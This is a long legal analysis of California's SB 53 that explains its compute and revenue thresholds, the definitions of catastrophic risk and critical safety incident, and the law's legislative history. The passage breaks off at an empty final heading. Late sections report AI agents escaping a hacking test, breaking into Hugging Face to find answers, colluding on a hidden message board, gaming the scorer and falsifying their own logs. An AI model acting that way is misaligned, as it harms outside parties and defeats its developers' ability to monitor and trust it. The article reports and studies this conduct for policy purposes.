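# California SB 53's Definitions of Catastrophic Risk and Critical Safety Incidents

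## The law and the companies it covers

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law about the dangers of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the developers of these models to publish how they handle the most serious risks, report certain events to the state, and not stop their safety staff from raising concerns. It does not set a safety standard that models must meet. The scope of these duties depends on two definitions. Companies must assess and disclose "catastrophic risk", which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. They must also report any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event. The Act does not require a company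 to assess dangers outside the first definition or report events outside the second.

Both definitions apply only to certain models from certain companies, and in December 2026 it became doubtful how many models those are.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The Act was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), his 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, submit to annual outside audits and keep the means to shut them down promptly. Both chambers passed it, but Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

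Newsom then convened a group of researchers, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. Lawmakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act early on AI and leaving the public exposed if they wait. *Trust but Verify* (2026), GovAI's study of how California is putting the Act into practice, calls this the "evidence dilemma". To generate the missing evidence, the working group recommended that companies disclose their safety practices, that employees who speak up be protected, and that the state collect reports of adverse events. Three weeks after the report, in a press release headed *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener announced amendments that wrote the group's recommendations into SB 53.

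Legislators then narrowed the bill before it reached the governor. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53* (2025), listed the cuts, several of which concern who has to comply. Legislators raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They dropped foundation models below the compute threshold, which an earlier version had covered. They replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation with a yearly report of recommendations. They also removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030. The committee called the remaining bill "very light-touch". Anthropic supported it, but two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it.

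### Foundation models, frontier models and their developers

The scope of the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), rests on four terms, each narrower than the one before.

A **foundation model** is an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to many different tasks. This includes the models behind ChatGPT and Claude but not a program that only looks for tumours in scans. A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications), the same number used in SB 1047. A **frontier developer** is a person or company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and has itself used or intends to use that much computing power on it. A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates,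 had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

The count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward), or other material modification by the developer. For example, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, but it becomes one if the developer then uses 3 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26.

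The definition counts computing power that a company intends to use, so a company becomes a frontier developer on the first day of a large enough training run, months before release and even if it never releases the model. The company must itself have used or intend to use that computing power, so a firm that downloads and fine-tunes another developer's model is not a frontier developer, even if the cumulative count puts the tuned model over the threshold. The revenue test includes affiliates, which prevents a wealthy parent company from staying in the lighter class by placing its laboratory in a subsidiary with little revenue. However, a start-up that spends billions of dollars of investors' money on training but sells little remains in that class.

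### What each company owes

The table sets out the duties, with the definition on which each depends. Cal OES is the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services.

| Duty | Who owes it | Definition it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a "frontier AI framework" on assessing and limiting the gravest risks, comply with it and review it yearly | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk; also critical safety incident, for the part on identifying and handling incidents |
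| Publish a basic transparency report on releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | All frontier developers | Neither |
| Add summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk |
| Send Cal OES summaries of risk assessments for models in use inside the company | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk |
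| Report incidents to Cal OES | All frontier developers | Critical safety incident |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about risk from frontier models or its management | All frontier developers | Catastrophic risk |
| Make no such statement about compliance with the framework | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk, through the framework |
| Neither gag nor punish safety staff who report dangers or violations, and notify them of their rights | All frontier developers | Both, as restated in the Labor Code |
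| Run an anonymous internal channel for such reports | Large frontier developers | Both, as restated in the Labor Code |

The lightest duty, publishing a basic transparency report, is the only one that depends on neither definition. The report gives the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. "Catastrophic risk" affects more duties than the table shows, because two of the four kinds of critical safety incident are defined by reference to it. The law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no set penalty.

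### Does anyone cross the compute line?

In August 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had chaired the privacy committee when it analysed the bill, said that no frontier company met the Act's thresholds when it passed. She must have been referring to the threshold for computing power, since Google's parent company takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year and would have met the one for revenue. Her claim is hard to check because the definition of a frontier developer covers unfinished and planned training runs as well as finished models, and developers do not have to state training compute in their transparency reports. The committee's analysis listed OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of frontier models but gave no compute figures for them.

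Legislators had reason to think that the compute threshold would soon cover the leading models, whether or not it already did in 2025. The committee attributed AI progress mostly to scaling, which means using more resources for each training run. It cited a projection that some 2026 models would require about 100 times as much compute as models from 2023.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. His figure seems to include most of the computation that the statute counts. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish had clarified on Twitter that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage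 of training, which would have been the largest omission. That report is second-hand but specific.

Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, thinks it likely that Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes continue training older models instead of starting afresh. The Act counts the older model's operations toward the new model's total, so a company that counted only the latest training would undercount. Nesov also suggests that one Claude model may have been trained partly by distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. The Act does not specify whether the stronger model's compute then counts. Its wording (a training run, plus modifications to a preceding model) suggests that it does not. If so, a developer could train one very large model under the Act and derive from it a series of capable smaller models that the Act would not cover.

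Outsiders have little hope of settling such questions by estimate. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations for each active parameter (a number in the part of the network at work on a given piece of text) and each token (a word or fragment of a word). Nesov had at first supposed that the Claude Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and saw 120 tokens for each:

6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^26

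After Anthropic's disclosure he revised this to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each:

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^25

Both sets of inputs are guesses, and two moderate revisions moved the same models' estimated compute from three times the threshold to less than three quarters of it. Knowing how many chips ran and for how long does not help much either, because a chip typically performs about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and the Act counts all operations equally, whatever their precision.

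A company's published framework is also weak evidence that a model is over the law's threshold. The Legislature noted in its findings that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. A company therefore does not admit that a model is over the threshold by having a framework or applying it to that model.

### Below the line

The duties that apply to a model under 10^26 operations depend on what else its developer has trained. Kaplan referred to "most" models, which Nesov reads as leaving room for Anthropic's strongest, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, to lie above the threshold, probably along with Opus 5.5. If he is right, Anthropic is a frontier developer and has the full set of duties for those models. It need not apply its framework to its other models or publish transparency reports when it releases them, and the Act only encourages it to report incidents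 that involve them.

SB 53's whistleblower protections also cover a frontier developer's smaller models. The Labor Code sections repeat the definition of catastrophic risk with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model", so a safety employee at Anthropic who believes that one of the company's smaller models poses such a risk can report it to the Attorney General. These sections bind only frontier developers, so staff at a company that has never begun a training run of the required size must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

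One argument for keeping the threshold at 10^26 operations is that the Legislature wanted to reach "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind them, and the Act still does so if the strongest models are indeed above that level. Nesov adds that dangerous capabilities may continue to need that much compute. But a fixed number of operations produces more capability every year, so the models below the threshold get stronger while the Act's text stays the same. Suppose Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the methods that arrived in 2026 are about three times as efficient. A new model of equal strength would then need roughly 10^26 operations, right at the threshold, and another improvement of the same size would cut that to a third. The Legislature partly anticipated this when it found that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier might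 one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation might then be necessary.

### The yearly review

The California Department of Technology advises the Legislature on keeping the Act's scope up to date but cannot change the scope itself. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must assess recent developments and recommend whether and how to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer.

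The statute gives the department a standard for each term. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to companies that are themselves at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those with ample resources. The first definition already seems to fall short of its standard, because Kaplan described models below the threshold that had advanced the frontier. The department must also consult industry, academics and the open-source community, and align with any federal definition so far as the Act's purposes allow. It must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold lets a company tell in advance, since it budgets its operations before it starts, but the total is hard for outsiders to verify. Requiring developers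 to disclose their training compute would help with verification, but it would not address changes over time in what 10^26 operations can achieve.

The department may deliver its advice during a larger rewrite of the law. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued in September, led to recommendations on 18 November. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), these include baseline safety standards for all AI developers and wider incident reporting, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Standards for every developer would make the compute threshold much less important.

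The department's list does not include "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident." The department may advise every year on which companies and models the Act should cover, but the statute does not require it to recommend whether to change the 50-casualty threshold or the four kinds of incident.

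## What counts as a catastrophic risk

Section 22757.11(c)(1) of the California Business and Professions Code defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above a certain size. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or one of four crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The law then lists three exclusions.

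The definition's conditions about a single incident and human oversight probably exclude more risks than its harm thresholds do, though most summaries focus on the thresholds.

### The risk and the developer's part in it

The definition covers harm that might happen, so a company can have a catastrophic risk to manage even in a year when its models hurt nobody. The risk must be foreseeable, so a disaster that nobody could have predicted was not a catastrophic risk beforehand. The Act sets no probability at which a risk becomes "foreseeable" or "material". In practice, each large developer decides this itself, and two companies may lawfully decide differently, because each developer's framework must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose such a risk.

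The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected that this vagueness left too much to whistleblowers and regulators. Its letter appears in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the 16 July hearing. The group's concern about the missing standard was reasonable, but the phrase it criticized, "materially likely", was not in the definition the committee reproduced.

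The risk must come from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. Storage covers model weights that could be stolen from a server, and use covers the company's own work with the model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, so publishing the weights for download counts. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model is not deployment, but a risk that arises during such tests could still come from the model's development.

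In September 2025, three industry associations asked legislators to state that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. The enacted text omits this limit. If criminals download a frontier model and remove its safeguards, the original release may still count as the deployment that contributed to the harm. The contribution must be "material", a term the law also leaves undefined, but it need not be the main cause.

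### More than 50 people or more than $1 billion

The Act requires death or serious injury to "more than 50 people", which means at least 51. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* misstates this as "50 or more". Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough. Casualties cannot be combined with property damage to reach the threshold, because the Act joins the two with "or" and provides no way to convert one into the other.

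The Act does not define "serious injury". Elsewhere it refers to "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury", so a lawyer could argue that "serious injury" also includes severe psychological harm. Another could respond that the difference in wording is only loose drafting.

A risk can also meet the harm threshold if it involves more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property, tangible or intangible. Stolen cryptocurrency and wiped databases therefore count. Wages and sales lost during a blackout may not, since they are lost income rather than damaged property. Under Section 22757.16, a loss in the value of equity does not count. If an attack destroys $200 million of equipment and the victim's shares then lose $30 billion in value, the property damage is still $200 million.

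All of the harm must arise from "a single incident", which the Act also leaves undefined. The 8 July 2025 version of the bill covered a single incident, scheme or course of conduct. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) called that wording contradictory and far too broad, and by September the bill no longer included "scheme" or "course of conduct". A court could still treat simultaneous attacks on twenty banks as one incident, especially as the Act calls for a liberal construction, but the deletion is evidence against reading the phrase much more broadly than that.

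### What the model must be doing

The clause on weapons covers expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, even if a person directs the whole project. The committee cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and to get detailed protocols for making them. It also cited a drug-design system that generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in six hours after researchers altered it to reward toxicity. The Act covers only general-purpose models, so it would not apply to a specialised system like that one.

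For cyberattacks and crimes the condition is much stricter. The model must act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct must be a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The oversight condition applies to cyberattacks as well as to the crimes. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* gets this right with the words "Autonomous cyberattack", but it is easy to miss. **A cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help is outside this clause, however much damage it does.**

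Senator Wiener, who wrote the bill, gave an example that fits the cyberattack clause badly. At the hearing on 11 September 2025, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), he warned of models that could make banks or the power grid easier to knock out. Such a model would be assisting an attack. The July bill covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the enacted Act does not cover assistance with cyberattacks. The committee's September analysis also kept its earlier rationale that large cyberattacks once required a skilled computer scientist, which is mainly a reason to worry about unskilled people with AI help.

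The Act has no test for how much oversight is "meaningful". Someone who approves each step of an attack clearly supervises it, and someone who tells a model to rob a bank and returns three days later probably does not, but it is hard to say whether an operator who checks in once a day does.

The list of crimes also has gaps. The July bill included any "serious or violent felony", which covers arson and kidnapping. Under the enacted list, a model that burned down $2 billion worth of empty warehouses would count only if it did so through a cyberattack. The words "if the conduct had been committed by a human" make it unnecessary to decide whether a model can be guilty of a crime, but murder and theft depend on intent, so somebody still has to decide what intent to assume.

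The last clause covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". It requires no crime and does not mention human oversight. A court would have reason to read it narrowly, as covering only a model that itself escapes or resists control. The clause could arguably also apply whenever a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, but that reading would bring back many of the human-directed attacks that the previous clause leaves out.

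### The exclusions

The Act excludes risk from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot rely on this exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The exclusion also does not clearly cover a working protocol that a model assembles from twenty scattered papers, because the public material is in a different form.

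The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, but not of state or foreign governments. The remaining exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

All three correspond to exclusions CalChamber requested in its July letter: publicly available data, "nonmaterial contribution" and "federation operation" (presumably federal operations). In the same letter, CalChamber asked legislators to leave out blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats, but those stayed in.

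### Worked cases

The table applies the enacted definition and the one in the 8 July 2025 version of the bill to the same events. Each case assumes a frontier model, a foreseeable and material risk, and a material contribution to the event. "Inside" means that the risk of such an event counts as a catastrophic risk under that definition.

| Event | Enacted Act | Bill of 8 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
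| An unsupervised model attacks a factory's control system and seriously injures 50 people | Outside | Outside; it required more than 100 |
| The same attack seriously injures 51 people | Inside | Outside |
| The same attack seriously injures 40 people and destroys $900 million of property | Outside; the two harms do not add up | Outside |
| An unsupervised model commits twenty separate frauds of $100 million each | Outside, unless they form a single incident | Inside, if they form one scheme or course of conduct |
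| An unsupervised attack does little damage, but the victim's shares lose $30 billion | Outside | Unclear; it had no rule on equity |
| Hackers direct a model in an attack that destroys $2 billion of property | Outside | Inside, as assistance in a cyberattack |
| A model carries out that $2 billion attack unsupervised | Inside | Inside |

### A theft through a hijacked AI tool

The definition is harder to apply when thieves take over somebody else's AI. Suppose hackers spent months preparing to rob a cryptocurrency exchange, hijacked an AI tool the exchange was running, and stole $6 billion.

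The loss would be six times the Act's threshold, cryptocurrency is property, and a single theft is most naturally read as a single incident. Human oversight is the harder condition. The clause on cyberattacks and crimes would not cover the theft if people planned and ran the operation and the tool helped with only one step. It could cover the theft if the hijacked tool carried it out largely unsupervised.

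The incident could also qualify under the clause on evading control, since the exchange would have lost control of a tool it was using. But a tool that obeys a hijacker has not clearly evaded anyone's control, and the Act does not specify whether the "user" of a hijacked tool is the exchange or the hijacker.

To settle the matter, an investigator would have to find out:

- which model the tool ran on, and whether its training took more than 10^26 operations
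- what the tool did, from revealing a password to moving the money
- how closely the attackers steered it
- whether the model's developer could have foreseen this kind of misuse

### Where the figures came from

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Newsom vetoed that year, used the term "critical harm". The term included weapons that caused "mass casualties", a phrase the bill did not define. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from criminal conduct by a model under limited human oversight. The definition applied even if a model only gave "precise instructions" for such a cyberattack. It also covered other grave harms of comparable severity, a catch-all that SB 53 lacks.

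The SB 53 text of 8 July 2025 replaced "mass casualties" with death or serious injury to more than 100 people, and raised the property damage threshold from $500 million to more than $1 billion. The model was probably New York's RAISE Act, which had just passed both houses of that state's legislature and used 100 people and $1 billion. The committee noted that the two bills defined the risks similarly. It wrote that the high threshold would capture "only the most dire situations", but did not explain why the property figure had doubled.

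The committee's amendments of 16 July then lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50. The committee discussed its main amendments one by one, including those on revenue, audits and penalties, but gave no reason for this change, which appears only in the marked-up text.

The September rewrite kept both figures but narrowed most of the wording around them. The committee said the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said at the September hearing that they came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders.

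SB 53 does not adjust its $1 billion property damage threshold for inflation, so the threshold will slowly fall in real terms. At 3 per cent inflation, it would be worth about $740 million in today's money after ten years. SB 1047 would have raised its dollar figure with inflation every year.

### The dispute over the threshold

By September, nine business groups either opposed the bill or opposed it unless amended. Supporters included Anthropic, labour unions, the University of California and AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research.

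Most of the industry groups thought the definition was too broad. The Chamber of Progress said it covered hypothetical scenarios, and called the evasion of human control a "highly abstract" risk. Wiener replied in a California Senate press release by quoting the governor's working group, which had found that evidence on weapons risks and loss of control had grown even since its March 2025 draft. The companies' own documents were stronger evidence that the risks were not merely hypothetical. The committee quoted OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 and o4-mini models, in which OpenAI wrote that the models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

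At the July hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript, Robert Boykin of the trade association TechNet suggested that incident reporting might be better coordinated nationally. Anthropic wrote that federal regulation would be ideal but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Wiener said that Congress had not passed even a basic data privacy law. This dispute is about who should regulate, and Congress would face the same choice of thresholds in writing a federal law.

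The committee's own account of AI risk supports the opposite complaint, that the definition leaves out too much. The committee described mass persuasion, biased systems and job losses, none of which is likely to injure 51 people in a single incident. Wiener said that cases in which chatbots encourage children to kill themselves "may or may not" fall within the definitions. The enacted definitions almost certainly exclude these cases because the deaths happen one at a time.

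Wiener answered in July that other bills dealt with deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination, and that this one was about catastrophes. That answer is reasonable for harms of a different kind, but less so for the twenty frauds in the table, which involve the same conduct as a single $1.1 billion theft and do more total damage. Software can repeat a successful fraud at little extra cost, so a rule that counts each incident separately suits AI badly.

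CalChamber also argued that safety protocols work better when they focus on a few categories of risk, and that legislators should look for dangers beyond those, such as ransomware, that ordinary software has long posed. The argument has some merit, because readers learn little from a disclosure that covers every conceivable misuse. But SB 1047 had a wider definition and far heavier duties, including a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A broad definition burdens companies less when their main duty is to publish an assessment.

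The casualty figure is probably the least important part of the definition. Nobody assessing a model before release can predict whether an attack would injure 45 people or 55, and a model that could help build a biological weapon could harm far more people than that. The figure matters more after an event, when someone has to count the victims. The oversight condition affects assessments from the start, because a developer can leave human-directed hacking out of its published summaries of catastrophic risk and still comply with the Act.

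## What counts as a critical safety incident

A company assesses catastrophic risk before anything has gone wrong and reports a critical safety incident afterwards. Section 22757.11(d), in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury as a result
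- harm from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it kills or injures someone
- a frontier model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk and does not happen in an evaluation designed to elicit it

Only the clause on deception can make a near miss reportable. The other three all require harm.

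### Stolen weights and lost control

A single bodily injury, even a minor one, meets the harm requirement in the clauses on weights and on loss of control. But the theft of a frontier model's weights is not an incident in itself, however dangerous the model. If thieves copy the weights in March and use them to hurt someone in October, the incident exists only from October. The developer may never learn of it, because it cannot see what thieves do with a model on their own machines.

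The weights clause does not cover a person who tricks a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, because that person has only seen the model's output. The clause also does not require a human intruder, so it could cover a model that copied its own weights to an outside server if somebody was hurt as a result.

The Act does not define "loss of control". At an Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026, transcribed by CalMatters, John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, said the term has both technical and legal meanings. He said the company considers, among other things, whether a model is pursuing the objective it was given and whether humans could contain it. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computers to finish its assigned task might still count as under control by the first test.

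Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the same hearing that a loss of control would have to threaten 50 people or $1 billion of property. That is roughly the test for a catastrophic risk, but a loss of control is reportable even if it only breaks one person's arm. A loss of control that only damages property is not reportable unless another clause covers it.

### When has a catastrophic risk materialized?

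On a narrow reading, a catastrophic risk materializes only when an incident exceeds the Act's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. On a broad reading, it materializes when the dangerous event happens, such as an unsupervised cyberattack that could have killed hundreds, and any resulting harm is reportable.

The clause refers to "harm" without giving a figure, and the Act calls for a liberal construction, both of which favour the broad reading. But it would be odd to say that the risk of a mass-casualty event had materialized when one person was slightly hurt. Arnold and Llerena (2026) assume the narrow reading in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law and AI. Bauer-Kahan also assumed it at the hearing, but neither interpretation is a ruling.

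Suppose someone has a model attack a hospital's network unsupervised, and three patients die. The model did as it was told, so nobody lost control of it, and the deaths are reportable only on the broad reading. The choice of reading matters even more for property damage, because the clauses on weights and loss of control don't cover it. On the narrow reading, an unsupervised attack that destroys $900 million of equipment and injures nobody falls outside all three harm-based clauses.

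Neither reading covers an example that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave in September 2025. The committee wrote that if a developer discovers its model helped develop a bioweapon, that is a critical incident the developer must report to law enforcement. Under the text the committee was analysing, the discovery is not a critical safety incident until the weapon harms someone.

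### Deceiving the developer

The deception clause can apply even if no one is harmed, but all of its conditions must be met. The model must deceive its own developer, so lying to a user or another company does not count. It must do so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, though the text does not require the attempt to succeed.

The exception for evaluations applies only to tests designed to elicit this behaviour, such as giving a model a reason to switch off its monitor to see whether it does. A model that deceives its developer during a mathematics test is still covered by the definition. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running in July 2026. That overstates the exception, since OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack.

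Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the Act does not specify a baseline for the increase. The natural baseline is the developer's own earlier assessment. Under that reading, a company that had already rated its model as very dangerous would have less to report than one that had thought its model safe.

### What changed in September 2025

Legislators added most of these conditions late. According to CalMatters' transcript, Bauer-Kahan opened the 11 September 2025 hearing by explaining that the bill was back in committee because of substantial amendments on the Assembly floor. The table compares the definition in the July bill, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set it out, with the two definitions in the enacted law. One governs reports to Cal OES, and the other, in section 1107 of the Labor Code, applies to whistleblowers.

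| | Bill of 8 July 2025 | Enacted: reports to Cal OES | Enacted: whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Foundation models | Frontier models | Foundation models |
| Compromised weights | No harm required | Death or bodily injury | Death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property |
| Materialized catastrophic risk | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury | Death or bodily injury |
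| Deception of the developer | No added risk required | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Materially increased catastrophic risk |

The committee summarised these changes as limiting certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". That is accurate for compromised weights, but loss of control already required harm, and the amendment removed property damage from the kinds of harm that count. Deception still doesn't have to cause harm, but it must now demonstrate added risk.

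The San Francisco Public Press criticised the removal of the duty to report thefts of model weights that cause no physical harm. It also reported that Wiener could not remember the reasons for the late amendments when asked soon after the bill passed. The criticism is fair, because nobody can take back stolen weights and the injury may come long after the state could have helped. But the July wording was too broad. It covered any unauthorized access, so an engineer who opened a weights file without permission would have caused a critical safety incident. Legislators could have fixed that by limiting the clause to theft and tampering, without requiring an injury.

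The whistleblower version is broader because it counts property damage from compromised weights. Weights are valuable, so a lawyer could argue that their theft is itself a loss of property, which would make nearly every theft a critical safety incident. The statute does not explain the difference between the versions.

The difference has limited effect, because the Labor Code uses the term only to identify the employees it protects, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and a danger can exist before any harm. The text therefore does not support the Public Press's claim that the law protects them only when they report one of the four kinds of incident, which would mostly mean after someone had been hurt. The paper had better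 reason to complain about who is covered, because the September changes left out contractors and employees without a safety role.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible. The intrusion lasted several days and involved about 17,600 actions, according to a Politico report quoted in *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper for the August hearing.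 No one was physically injured, and the known financial harm was limited.

Jonathan Snow, the deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, told that hearing that the event "did not meet the threshold". It is unclear which threshold he meant, because he was referring to earlier remarks in which Bauer-Kahan had complained both that no company met the Act's thresholds when it passed and that the 50-person and $1 billion figures left "gaping holes". Neither mentioned the deception clause, which was the most likely to apply. The background paper also left it out, describing reportable incidents as those that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

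Snow was also more definite than OpenAI. Earlier in the hearing, Lindsay had declined to give a legal classification because the company was still investigating.

Arnold and Llerena had gone through the deception clause in July. They found each condition uncertain:

- **Deception.** The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information, which may count as deceiving OpenAI. But they may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and public reports did not show whether they had tried to hide it.
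- **The exception for evaluations.** The exception arguably did not apply. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on a set task in a controlled environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company.
- **Increased catastrophic risk.** This was the hardest condition to meet. Greater hacking ability does raise the potential for catastrophe, but so do most improvements in AI models, and this incident was a long way from mass injury or enormous property damage.

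They concluded that OpenAI was arguably not required to report the event.

Important evidence about the first condition came out only after Cal OES and Arnold and Llerena had given their views. On 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which presents the results of six days' work at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that the agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. In a summary published the next day under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents spent days on ways to trick the scorer into accepting cheats and tried to tamper with logs. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the agents had faked parts of their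 own activity logs.

This makes the deception condition much easier to meet, because a developer's logs are part of its monitoring and falsifying them is deceptive in the ordinary sense. The remaining dispute is about added risk. Arnold and Llerena are right that a gain in hacking ability alone proves little, since otherwise every strong new model would qualify. But agents falsifying records while attacking a real company is stronger evidence than a high score on a hacking test, because it shows that the developer may not notice such an attack in time to stop it. The case for a duty to report is therefore stronger than it was on 10 August, though still not conclusive. It fails if neither model took more than 10^26 operations to train.

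Under the broad reading of "materialization," an unsupervised cyberattack by escaped agents could also count as a catastrophic risk that materialized, with Hugging Face's losses as the resulting harm. Someone would still have to show that such an attack had posed a foreseeable and material risk of harm on the scale the statute requires.

Anthropic's own incidents are easier to classify. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at the company, told the August hearing that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. An outside evaluator had left the internet connection open, so the models had not escaped, and nothing in Guru's account suggests that they deceived Anthropic. She added that one of the models was not a frontier model, in which case the Act would encourage but not require a report. On the narrow reading of "materialization", break-ins like these that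 involve no deception must be reported only if they injure someone or cause harm on a catastrophic scale.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in because the bill could be triggered in several ways. Its definition of an AI safety incident largely supports him. It covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in any of four ways, including a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. Agents that escape a test environment and attack an outside company fit both descriptions. The definition did not require injury or deception, and it had no exception for evaluations.

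However, the increase in risk would still have been open to dispute, as it is under SB 53's deception clause. SB 1047 also used the same compute threshold as SB 53 and covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it might not have applied to these models.

The July 2025 text of SB 53 might have covered the break-in more easily. It included any loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", with no minimum amount. Hugging Face's losses from investigating and responding to the intrusion would probably have been enough if OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the legal sense. The September amendments, which Wiener accepted, may therefore have mattered as much as the veto.

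### Proposals to widen the definition

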